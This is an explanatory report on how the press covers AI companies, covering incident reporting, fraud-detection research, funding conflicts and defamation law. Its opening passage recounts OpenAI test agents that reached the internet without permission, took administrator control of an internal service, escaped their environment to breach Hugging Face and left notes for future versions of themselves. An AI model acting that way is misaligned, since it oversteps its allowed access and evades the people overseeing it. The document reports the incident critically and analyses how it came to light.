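In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test that later led to the breach. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, one day before the agents escaped again. The leaders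 handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on these missed warnings.

The claim that "OpenAI did not notice" was therefore true of the break-in but not of the weeks before it, when people at the company saw early signals and did not act on them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It went further in a shorter summary published the same day, saying that they "should have".

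OpenAI might have published all of this without Reuters. Its first statement had promised more detail, and the company told Reuters that a technical report was coming. But Reuters clearly made the delay public sooner, 12 days before OpenAI described its discovery at Black Hat and 33 days before the technical report.

Reporters also pointed out gaps in the technical report. Forlini noted that it omits the prompt (the written instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents) and that the company did not respond to a question about it. The report names Modal but calls another affected service only "Organization 1".

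### What the attorneys general took from Reuters

The 12 days mattered because state officials acted during them. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, protect staff whistleblowers from retaliation and stop the kind of test that had led to the breach.

Few of these demands rest on the reporting alone. One that does covers documents on any case in which an agent "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", which is Reuters' wording. Another covers OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion. It does not quote the reporting, but it follows from the letter's charge that OpenAI worked out its responsibility only after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, and the source for that sequence was Reuters. A category on staff complaints and extra human monitoring fits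 Reuters' claim about overstretched employees, though the letter does not make the link.

The attorneys general quote OpenAI's statement of 21 July in their demand to stop the tests and in the categories on exposed credentials and on hacking evaluations. They cite nothing for their demand to protect whistleblowers and do not give a reason for it, though it would be a natural response to a story that depended on insiders.

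Reuters contributed more to the attorneys general's accusation than to their demands. They argued that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks", which makes a company look negligent rather than just unlucky. They cited three warning signs, all taken from Reuters: the notes, the disconnected monitoring and the overloaded staff.

The attorneys general's letter made the evidence look firmer than Reuters had. Reuters attributed the notes to three people and the disconnected monitoring to one, but the letter quotes both passages without those attributions. It also omits Reuters' warning that it could not establish a link between these incidents and the breach. Of the three signs, OpenAI later confirmed only the notes. The attorneys general would have had a stronger case three weeks later, when the company admitted to the 27 June alert.

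On 20 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 14 September (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). He is investigating whether OpenAI broke a state law against deceptive trade practices by failing to ensure the safety of its products (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena uses OpenAI's statement and Hugging Face's timeline to define the incident, but request 13 repeats the passage about the notes and cites Reuters for it in a footnote. Within four weeks, a claim that three unnamed people had made to reporters became part of a legal order.

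California's inquiry is harder to credit to the press. The state's attorney general opened it in September, after OpenAI had published its report, and had served a subpoena by 2 October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

The Alabama subpoena could also put reporters' sources at risk. Request 8 orders OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and request 9 asks for the related documents. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but it would also require OpenAI to compile the names of its internal critics, who may include some of Reuters' sources. Marshall had signed the August letter demanding that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, but the subpoena does not repeat that demand.

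## How reliable and how complete is press reporting on AI companies?

Readers could check Reuters' account of the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI later published its own. Few stories about AI companies can be checked this way, and nobody can list the stories that reporters missed. Economists have been better able to assess press coverage of other industries, where they can compare the news with court and regulatory records of wrongdoing.

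### How much wrongdoing the press finds elsewhere

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7%. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raised the press's share to 24%, probably because a reporter gains more from exposing a big fraud than a small one.

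The researchers credited the press only when a story attributed its information to no source, named or unnamed. Under that rule, the Washington Post's story on the testing of GPT-4o, which relied on three anonymous insiders, would probably count as a detection by employees. The 13% figure therefore leaves out much of what AI reporters do, which is publish what employees tell them.

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, searched an archive of nearly 8,000 publications for early reports of 263 accounting frauds from 1987 to 2002, all drawn from cases the SEC had already pursued. The press had alleged fraud before the company or the SEC announced anything in 75 of them, or 29%, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Most of those stories repeated allegations by analysts or in lawsuits.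 Reporters' own investigations came first in just over 10% of the 263 cases. Share prices fell by 12.6% on average after stories with new information, and barely moved after the others.

The two samples cover companies of different sizes, but both suggest that original reporting exposes roughly one in ten known frauds. Neither study can count undiscovered frauds. Miller's also leaves out false alarms, as CJR points out, so it measures how often reporters were the first to expose a fraud but not how often their accusations were correct.

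Reporters may also prevent wrongdoing, which a count of exposed frauds would not include. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter looked for this effect by comparing facilities that lost a local newspaper with facilities that did not. Their data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 facilities of listed companies from 2000 to 2017. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and the dollar value of penalties by 15.2%. The rise was concentrated in counties that had only one paper.

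More violations came to light after local newspapers closed. If newspapers only exposed violations, the number should have fallen, so companies probably behaved worse when fewer people were watching. A failing local economy could have caused both the closures and the violations, but the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took newspapers' classified advertising.

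### Why these figures may not carry over to AI

All three studies cover publicly traded companies. These companies publish audited accounts, which analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) search for problems. Many of the stories in Miller's sample started with analysts. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large as private companies, so reporters had far less of this material to work from.

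Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are publicly listed, but their filings contain little about particular AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents of harm from AI to the SEC filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

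The studies also needed an official list of wrongdoing to measure the press against. Much of the conduct that reporters reveal at AI companies is legal, such as OpenAI's decision to squeeze its tests of GPT-4o into a week. No agency keeps a list of broken safety promises, so researchers cannot calculate what share the press finds.

AI is also harder to investigate from outside, because a dangerous ability in an unreleased model leaves no public trace like the one that exposed a fraud in Miller's sample. Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, uncovered that fraud by calling the number on an advertisement for discounted computer equipment. The number led to a company that was quietly selling off a line of business while announcing strong results.

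Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable peers to move to a better job. A scoop about a famous AI company is valuable, so these companies probably attract more reporters than an average manufacturer does, but more reporters cannot make up for a lack of willing sources.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers and officials who want to know how often AI causes harm usually turn to public incident databases, which depend heavily on the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. When the paper was written, the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied most of the submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental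 organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort clusters of news articles. It had recorded 9,218 incidents.

An event that no outlet covers will usually be missing from the AI Incident Database. Its editors describe it as representative of "public incidents" and not of every incident known to the industry.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. Three of these described broad patterns, and by the researchers' highest count all 12 together covered about 110,000 conversations. The 4 million estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users, but it would have to be more than 36 times too high for the database entries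 to cover all such conversations.

The database also overstated the growth in harm. Matching entries rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold. Conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts tripled, so the chatbots' replies were probably getting safer even as the total harm grew. The most important figures behind the estimate of harmful conversations came from OpenAI, which had published the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal planning. News coverage could not have supplied this data.

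Some kinds of harm are more likely than others to go unrecorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users did not set, argues that news favours novel, emotive stories with measurable harm, such as a death, over technical incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that its sources probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Its data included no accounts from children, only from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms.

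News coverage also gives a lopsided picture of how companies respond. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that lawsuits and fines usually become public, while changes to a model or to internal policy rarely do. Readers may therefore be unable to tell a company that quietly fixed a fault from one that did nothing.

These gaps are widest for events inside frontier companies. To enter a database, an incident has to be noticed, recognised as an AI failure, recorded and passed to someone who will report it. In an internal test, only the company's employees and contractors can take any of these steps. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 could not have appeared in a news-based database at the time, because no outsider knew about them.

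### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

Investigations are expensive, and outside donors now pay for some of the reporting on AI. A dispute over this funding began in October 2025 with NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), a story about subpoenas OpenAI had sent to its critics. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters, places them in newsrooms and pays them. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI and featured in the story, was one of Tarbell's donors.

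Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for a story, not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the funding connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, answered that the centre keeps a "strict firewall" between its donors and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. A critical Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, quotes Tarbell as saying it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding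 of AI, not ideological alignment".

OpenAI was right that the story should have disclosed that an organisation complaining about the company helped to fund the reporter's employer. But this conflict of interest does not make the story false, and anyone who had received one of the subpoenas could produce it.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million for Tarbell from 11 funders since 2022. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000 of that, less than 1%. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records that the money was for grants to established journalists, a separate programme from the fellowship. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89%. Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which makes it the more important funder to disclose. Coefficient's communications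 director told Tani that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions.

Crosson's firewall addresses the concern that donors dictate stories, but not the concern that they influence which subjects get covered. The Future of Life Institute's grant record lists suggested topics for the journalists, including the inner workings of leading AI companies and their lobbying. A donor can increase coverage of a subject without interfering in any article. Tani, who thinks editors should be wary of such arrangements, notes that Tarbell fellows have written favourable stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic.

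Tarbell is expanding and plans to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for an NPR video podcast (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

OpenAI pays for journalism too, on a similar scale. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and counts $25 million in cash that has gone to US newsrooms in the last few years. Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica and has consulted for two of the organisations that distribute the money. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme that helps newsrooms use AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

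Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, writes that when he ran technology at ProPublica, which took part in the collaborative, he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's careful approach to AI. His account is useful, but it concerns how a newsroom uses AI, not how it covers OpenAI. OpenAI's money raises the same doubt as Tarbell's, because a grant may keep journalists from proposing certain stories.

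### Licences, lawsuits and rivals

AI companies have trained their models on large amounts of journalism, much of it without permission. Some news organisations have responded by selling them licences and others by suing. By May 2025 several dozen publishers had signed licensing deals with OpenAI or revenue-sharing deals with Perplexity, an AI search company, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study based on 34 interviews with people in news and technology. Interviewees' views of the deals ranged from "free money" to "a really scary moment for journalism". The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023 and has since sued Perplexity.

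A publisher might cover an AI company more favourably if it licenses content to that company, or more harshly if it is suing it. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Heese and colleagues cite research by Gurun and Butler, who found that local newspapers slant news in favour of local companies that advertise with them. Miller found no sign that advertising affected coverage of fraud, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007).

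Some news organisations have published damaging stories about AI companies after signing licensing deals with them. The Financial Times licensed its journalism to OpenAI in April 2024 and reported on the company's shrinking safety tests a year later. Reuters agreed to supply news to Meta's chatbot in October 2024, and ten months later it published the rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children. These cases cannot show whether a deal has ever led an editor to drop a story.

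The New York Times was already suing OpenAI when it reported the 2023 breach of the company's messaging system. The lawsuit gave the newspaper an interest in embarrassing OpenAI, but the breach was not in doubt because OpenAI's executives had already told their staff about it. A newspaper's financial interest is a reason to check its framing and choice of subject, but a weaker reason to doubt a fact the company accepts.

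Competitors are another interested source. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, has sued OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". An accurate article about such a letter can still serve the company that wrote it, because it spreads an allegation without testing it, like the stories in Miller's sample that repeated lawsuits.

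Litigation between rivals can also produce better evidence than reporters could get alone. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath about the 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman. The transcript, which later became public, described a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Unlike an anonymous interview, sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying. But each side chooses which questions to ask and which documents to file, so reporters still need to find what each side omitted.

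### Stories that were wrong

In 2017 researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published an experiment in which chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. The training did not reward the bots for using normal English, so they drifted into a repetitive shorthand, and the researchers changed the set-up. News outlets around the world then reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied publicly that changing an experiment was not the same as shutting down an AI. The BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes corrected the story within days.

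That correction was easy because the paper was public and its authors were free to talk. Reuters' mistakes about the Hugging Face breach, such as its description of a single rogue agent, went uncorrected for a month, until OpenAI and outside researchers published their reports. Company secrecy therefore makes reporting mistakes harder to avoid and slower to correct.

### Hostile to the companies, or too close to them?

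People who think the coverage is biased against AI companies can point to real incentives. Donors who fear AI pay some reporters' salaries, and some publishers are suing the companies. Publishers stand to lose readers to AI. The Tow Center cites an estimate by TollBit, a marketplace that sells publishers' content to AI firms, that AI search bots send 95.7% less traffic to websites than Google search does. Editors also prefer alarming stories to dull ones, so they rarely cover models that work as intended.

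These incentives have a clearer effect on which stories are published than on whether those stories are true. In the seven prominent investigations compared earlier, companies rarely denied the central fact, and OpenAI's complaint to NBC was about funding. A stronger case for press hostility toward the companies would need a list of damaging claims that turned out to be false, or evidence that newsrooms had dropped stories favourable to the companies.

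Other critics argue that journalism depends too much on the companies it covers. Dyck and colleagues note that a reporter known for exposing scandals can lose access to information. AI companies decide who gets interviews and early use of new models, and they supply newsrooms with grants, licence fees and software. The director of the Tow Center wrote in CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026) that AI companies are embedding themselves in newsrooms to suit their own objectives. The Pulitzer Center, which itself funds reporting on AI, accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026).

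The evidence that dependence on AI companies influences coverage is also mostly about incentives. Outlets with deals have published damaging investigations, so dependence has not silenced them in general. It is a more serious worry for routine coverage of new products, because the company is often the only source on how well its model performs, and a reporter who loses early access falls behind competitors.

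The clearest distortion is in which companies get investigated. Miller found that the press concentrated on certain types of company, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking ones. None of the seven investigations is mainly about Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI. Those three may have behaved better, kept their secrets better or attracted fewer reporters, and readers cannot tell which from the coverage alone.

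## How can a defamation claim stop or punish a story?

A company that objects to a story can sue the publisher for defamation, or threaten to. In the United States, a defamation claim almost never stops a story directly, because courts treat an order against future publication as a prior restraint, which the First Amendment forbids in nearly all cases. The company has to wait until the story appears and then sue for damages. But the threat can stop a story before publication, because defending against a suit is expensive.

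### What a claimant must prove in the United States

Defamation law varies by state, but the claimant must generally prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, that the defendant was at fault in doing so, and that the statement did harm.

A newspaper that repeats an insider's allegation is generally as responsible for it as the insider, even if it names the insider as its source. One exception covers fair and accurate reports of court records and official proceedings. For example, once Ilya Sutskever's sworn testimony against Sam Altman was in the court record, a newspaper could report it at much lower risk than the same accusation made in a private interview.

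In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court held that when a news outlet writes about a matter of public concern, the claimant has to prove the statement false. Small errors do not make a statement false if its gist is accurate. Reuters mistakenly described the Hugging Face attacker as a single rogue agent, but the error would probably not have supported a claim, because OpenAI later confirmed the story's main point about the delay.

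Opinions cannot be false, so they are generally not defamatory. But the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer can be liable for an opinion that implies a false fact. In the earlier example of a company that skipped a promised safety test, "the company skipped the test" is a statement of fact. "The company is reckless" is an opinion, at least if readers can see the facts behind it. Adding "in my opinion" does not turn a statement of fact into an opinion, so "in my opinion, the company faked its results" would be risky.

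Fault is the hardest element of defamation for a well-known company to prove. In 1960 The New York Times ran an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several minor errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964 in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It held that public officials must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court later extended the rule to public figures outside government.

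To prove recklessness under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the claimant must show that the publisher had serious doubts about the story and ran it anyway. Sloppy reporting is not enough, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. The claimant also needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

This rule gives a lawyer's letter to a newsroom some legal weight. A bare denial does little, since companies deny true stories too, but if the letter includes proof that the story is wrong, ignoring that proof is evidence of actual malice.

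A large AI company and its chief executive would normally count as public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court gave two reasons for requiring public figures to prove more: they can usually answer through the media, and they have generally chosen a public role. Both reasons apply to OpenAI and Altman, who can reach a worldwide audience within minutes and campaign over how governments should regulate AI. Size alone does not make a company a public figure, and courts also consider whether it had joined the controversy in question. A little-known supplier might count as a private claimant, as might a junior researcher whom a story accuses of hiding test results. In most states a private claimant need only prove negligence to win compensation.

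### Where the challenge to Sullivan stands

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor, defended Donald Trump at his first impeachment trial in 2020. He sued CNN for $300 million, arguing that the network had misrepresented him by leaving out part of an answer he gave in the Senate. The trial and appeal courts ruled for CNN, accepting that it had made mistakes but finding no actual malice, according to the National Constitution Center's *Another challenge to a landmark Supreme Court free press decision*. Dershowitz then asked the Supreme Court to abandon the actual malice rule.

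On 29 June 2026 the Court declined to hear the case. Four of the nine justices must agree to hear an appeal, and only Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch wanted to hear this one, as the National Constitution Center noted in *During final opinions week the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*. Thomas wrote in his dissent in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026) that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure. He argued that the founding generation, if anything, gave public figures stronger claims than other people.

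The Court's brief order gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court won’t revive Alan Dershowitz’s $300 million defamation suit against CNN* (Whitehurst, 2026). The other seven justices may support *Sullivan*, or may have thought this a poor case for reconsidering it. CNN had argued that Dershowitz would lose under any standard, according to Law & Crime. The Court had also turned away a challenge by the casino developer Steve Wynn in March 2025, according to Axios' *Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to landmark press freedom case* (2025). *Sullivan* therefore remains the law, and its opponents need two more votes for a hearing and three more for a majority.

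If they ever succeeded, states could let public figures win by proving negligence. Courts would then decide whether a careful reporter would have checked further, rather than what the reporter believed. That would be dangerous for anyone covering a secretive company, because there is often no second document to check.

### English law and the SPEECH Act

English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false. The Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales, made claims harder to bring but left the burden of proving truth on the defendant.

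| | United States, claimant is a public figure | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Claimant must prove the statement false | Defendant must prove it substantially true |
| Fault | Claimant must prove actual malice | Claimant need not prove fault; defendant can use a public interest defence |
| Harm | Many states presume harm from serious accusations | Claimant must show serious harm to reputation; a business must show serious financial loss, actual or likely |
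| Legal costs | Each side usually pays its own | The loser usually pays most of the winner's |

The difference matters most for stories that rest on anonymous sources. In England a newspaper that promised its sources anonymity cannot call them as witnesses without their consent, so it may be unable to prove that a true story is true. It would then have to rely on the public interest defence in section 4 of the Act, which protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. The court must make allowance for editorial judgement, but it still examines how the reporter checked the story and whether the company had a chance to respond.

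The public interest defence can also lapse after publication. The British businessman Arron Banks sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over remarks about his relationship with Russia in a TED talk and a tweet. He sued her personally rather than her newspaper, the Observer, which left her dependent on crowdfunding, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Cadwalladr won at trial in 2022. The judge held that the defence had stopped protecting the talk in April 2020, once the authorities had found no evidence that Banks had broken the law, but that Banks had not shown that the talk's continued publication after that caused him serious harm. In 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned only the finding on harm. Banks received £35,000 in damages, and Cadwalladr also had to pay a large share of his legal costs, which came to far more.

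An American company that sues an American publisher in London faces two barriers. Under section 9 of the 2013 Act, a claimant who sues a publisher based outside the UK must show that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for the case. The second barrier is the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after an English judgment against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book on terrorist financing had sold only 23 copies in England. Under that act, US courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the party seeking enforcement proves that the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or that the claimant would have won under American law too. An author who defeats enforcement can usually recover legal fees.

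The SPEECH Act protects only property in the United States. An American newsletter with no foreign assets could ignore an English judgment. The Guardian and the Financial Times could not, because they are based in London. Reuters would also be exposed, because it has staff and business in most countries where someone might sue it.

### Why a weak claim can work

In February 2012 the magazine Mother Jones published an article about Frank VanderSloot, an Idaho businessman whose company, Melaleuca, and its subsidiaries had given $1 million to a group supporting Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. The article discussed his record on gay rights. VanderSloot and Melaleuca sued in Idaho in 2013 for $74,999. They chose that amount to keep the California-based magazine in Idaho's state courts, because a federal court can hear this kind of dispute between residents of different states only if more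 than $75,000 is at stake.

Mother Jones won in October 2015 without a trial. Judge Darla Williamson held that some of the statements were substantially true and that others, such as "gay-bashing", were too open to interpretation to prove true or false, according to The Spokesman-Review. By then the defence had cost about $2.5 million, Courthouse News reported. The Institute for Nonprofit News' *Why media liability insurance is key to making sure your newsroom continues to exist* later estimated the total at $3 million. At least $750,000 of that came from the magazine's own budget and the rest from its insurer.

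The magazine won but recovered none of this money. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, and Idaho then had no anti-SLAPP law that made an exception. State law did allow a fee award against a frivolous claim, but *Why We're Stuck With $650,000 in Legal Fees* (2015) explained to the magazine's readers that the judge had written that this one was not frivolous. Readers donated more than $160,000 within a week.

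Outlets settle because it can cost less than defending the case. An outlet saves money by accepting any settlement below C + pJ, where C is what the outlet itself would pay to defend the case, p is its chance of losing and J is the likely award. For Mother Jones, C was at least $650,000 and J at most $74,999. Even with no chance of losing, the magazine would have saved money by accepting any settlement below $650,000, almost nine times what VanderSloot asked for. The strength of the claim hardly mattered, because it affects only p, and J was small compared with C.

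The formula leaves out the reasons to fight. The main ones are that paying to settle a claim over a true story damages an outlet's reputation and encourages other claimants. The formula also leaves out the claimant's costs. VanderSloot had to pay lawyers too, but he was Idaho's richest man. After losing, he claimed vindication because the judge had criticised the magazine's reporting as biased, and he pledged $1 million to help others sue Mother Jones and the "liberal press", according to East Idaho News.

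The actual malice rule also makes discovery more intrusive. Because the claimant has to prove what the reporter believed, the Supreme Court held in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that claimants may ask about reporters' thoughts and conversations with editors. A careful reporter will probably win under *Sullivan*, but she may first have to hand over her drafts and messages.

Even an insured outlet pays the first part of each claim, and its premiums rise after a suit. A ProPublica reporter whose story led to a suit wrote in ProPublica that the claimant eventually paid part of the newsroom's legal fees, but the insurer bore the vast majority of the cost. ProPublica's premiums then rose steeply, and its deductible for new cases is now much higher. The reporter also had to find a new mortgage lender while the suit was pending.

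Claimants can sue the outlet with the fewest resources. The BBC, the Boston Globe, the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times had all reported on Planet Aid, but the charity sued the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit with fewer resources than any of them. The center won, though its defense took millions of dollars and thousands of hours of work, according to WNYC Studios' *SLAPP Un-Happy*. It later merged with Mother Jones, partly to share insurance, fact-checking and lawyers, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

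Most AI newsletters have neither a merger partner nor an insurer. The specialist reporter who best understands an accusation may therefore not be able to afford to publish it, even if a large newspaper could publish and defend it.

### What threats from technology companies achieved

**Theranos** claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. In 2015 its lawyers, led by David Boies, tried to stop the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou from publishing evidence that the technology did not work. They sent the newspaper long letters threatening legal action and met its editors. The Journal published in October 2015, and Theranos never sued it. Theranos put harsher pressure on sources. Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) describes how lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz, a former employee, at the home of his grandfather, who sat on the Theranos board. Private investigators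 followed Tyler Shultz, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers. He refused to sign what Theranos wanted, but a source who could not afford lawyers might have signed. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

**Wirecard**, a German payments company, had help from officials who should have followed up reporting on it but acted against the reporters instead. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud at the company's Singapore office. Wirecard sued the newspaper, alleging misuse of trade secrets, and accused its reporters of working with short sellers. In February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, for suspected market manipulation.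 An outside law firm hired by the newspaper found no evidence of collusion, and in October the newspaper published internal documents that supported its reporting. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing, and prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters that September. The threats did not remove the stories, but for more than a year they diverted suspicion from the company to the reporters.

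In the **Appin** case, a preliminary court order kept a story offline for about ten months, though nobody had proved any of it false. In November 2023 Reuters published an investigation of Appin, an Indian company that it said had run a large hacking-for-hire business. A group calling itself the Association of Appin Training Centers sued in New Delhi, and in December a judge ordered Reuters to take the article down. Reuters removed it worldwide while it contested the order. In October 2024 the court found that the association had not made an adequate initial case and lifted the order, and Reuters restored the article. The SPEECH Act didn't help Reuters, because the order came from a court in a country where it operates.

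**Palantir**, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and armies, used a narrower legal claim against the Swiss magazine Republik. In December 2025 Republik reported, mainly from documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests, that Swiss authorities had repeatedly turned the company down. Palantir asked a court to make the magazine print its replies, but did not claim defamation or seek damages. Heise's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* explains that the Swiss right of reply does not require the court to decide whether the original statement was true. Palantir denied that it was trying to intimidate the magazine.

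On 12 June 2026 the Zurich Commercial Court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 requests. Most of the passages were interpretation, value judgements or reports of other people's allegations, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The court ordered Republik to print one short reply, on whether Palantir had originally developed its Foundry software for US operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Palantir had to pay 9,900 francs towards the magazine's legal expenses and 95% of the 9,000 francs in court costs. The International Press Institute's *Switzerland* press statement noted that the case could still go to the Federal Supreme Court. The institute considers the case an attempt to chill reporting, but the suit drew wider attention to the articles.

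**Figure AI**, which makes humanoid robots, has tried legal threats twice, with different results. In March 2024 the independent reporter Jack Poulson published a story about the company. Within about five hours, a law firm sent him a letter claiming that the material was confidential, and a second firm gave him a deadline the next day. Many lawyers could not take his case because they had conflicts of interest involving Figure AI, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI. Poulson took the story down, at least temporarily, as he explained in *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms* (2024).

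In April 2025 Fortune questioned a claim by Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" at a BMW factory. A BMW spokesman said that a single robot at a time had been practising one task outside production hours and had only recently begun doing it during production (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating...?*). Adcock accused Fortune of "downright lies" and said that Figure's lawyers would pursue defamation claims. No suit had surfaced by February 2026, according to The Mimic's *Figure AI and the $39 Billion Question*, and Fortune's article was still online in May 2026. Fortune had a named spokesman as the source for its central fact and a publisher behind the story. Poulson had neither, but he also faced a different legal claim, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

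### Have frontier AI companies sued reporters?

No frontier AI company is known to have sued a reporter for defamation. Private threats are harder to rule out, because neither side has to reveal a letter that led an editor to drop a story.

The nearest case involves X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought in March 2025. In November 2023 X Corp., then already owned by Musk, sued the watchdog group Media Matters and its reporter Eric Hananoki over their report that advertisements on X were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. The suit alleged interference with contracts and business disparagement rather than defamation. Business disparagement is a related claim over false statements that cause a business financial loss. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024 and blamed the cost of legal attacks, including this one. The suit had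 nothing to do with AI safety, but it shows that at least one owner of a frontier company is willing to sue a named reporter.

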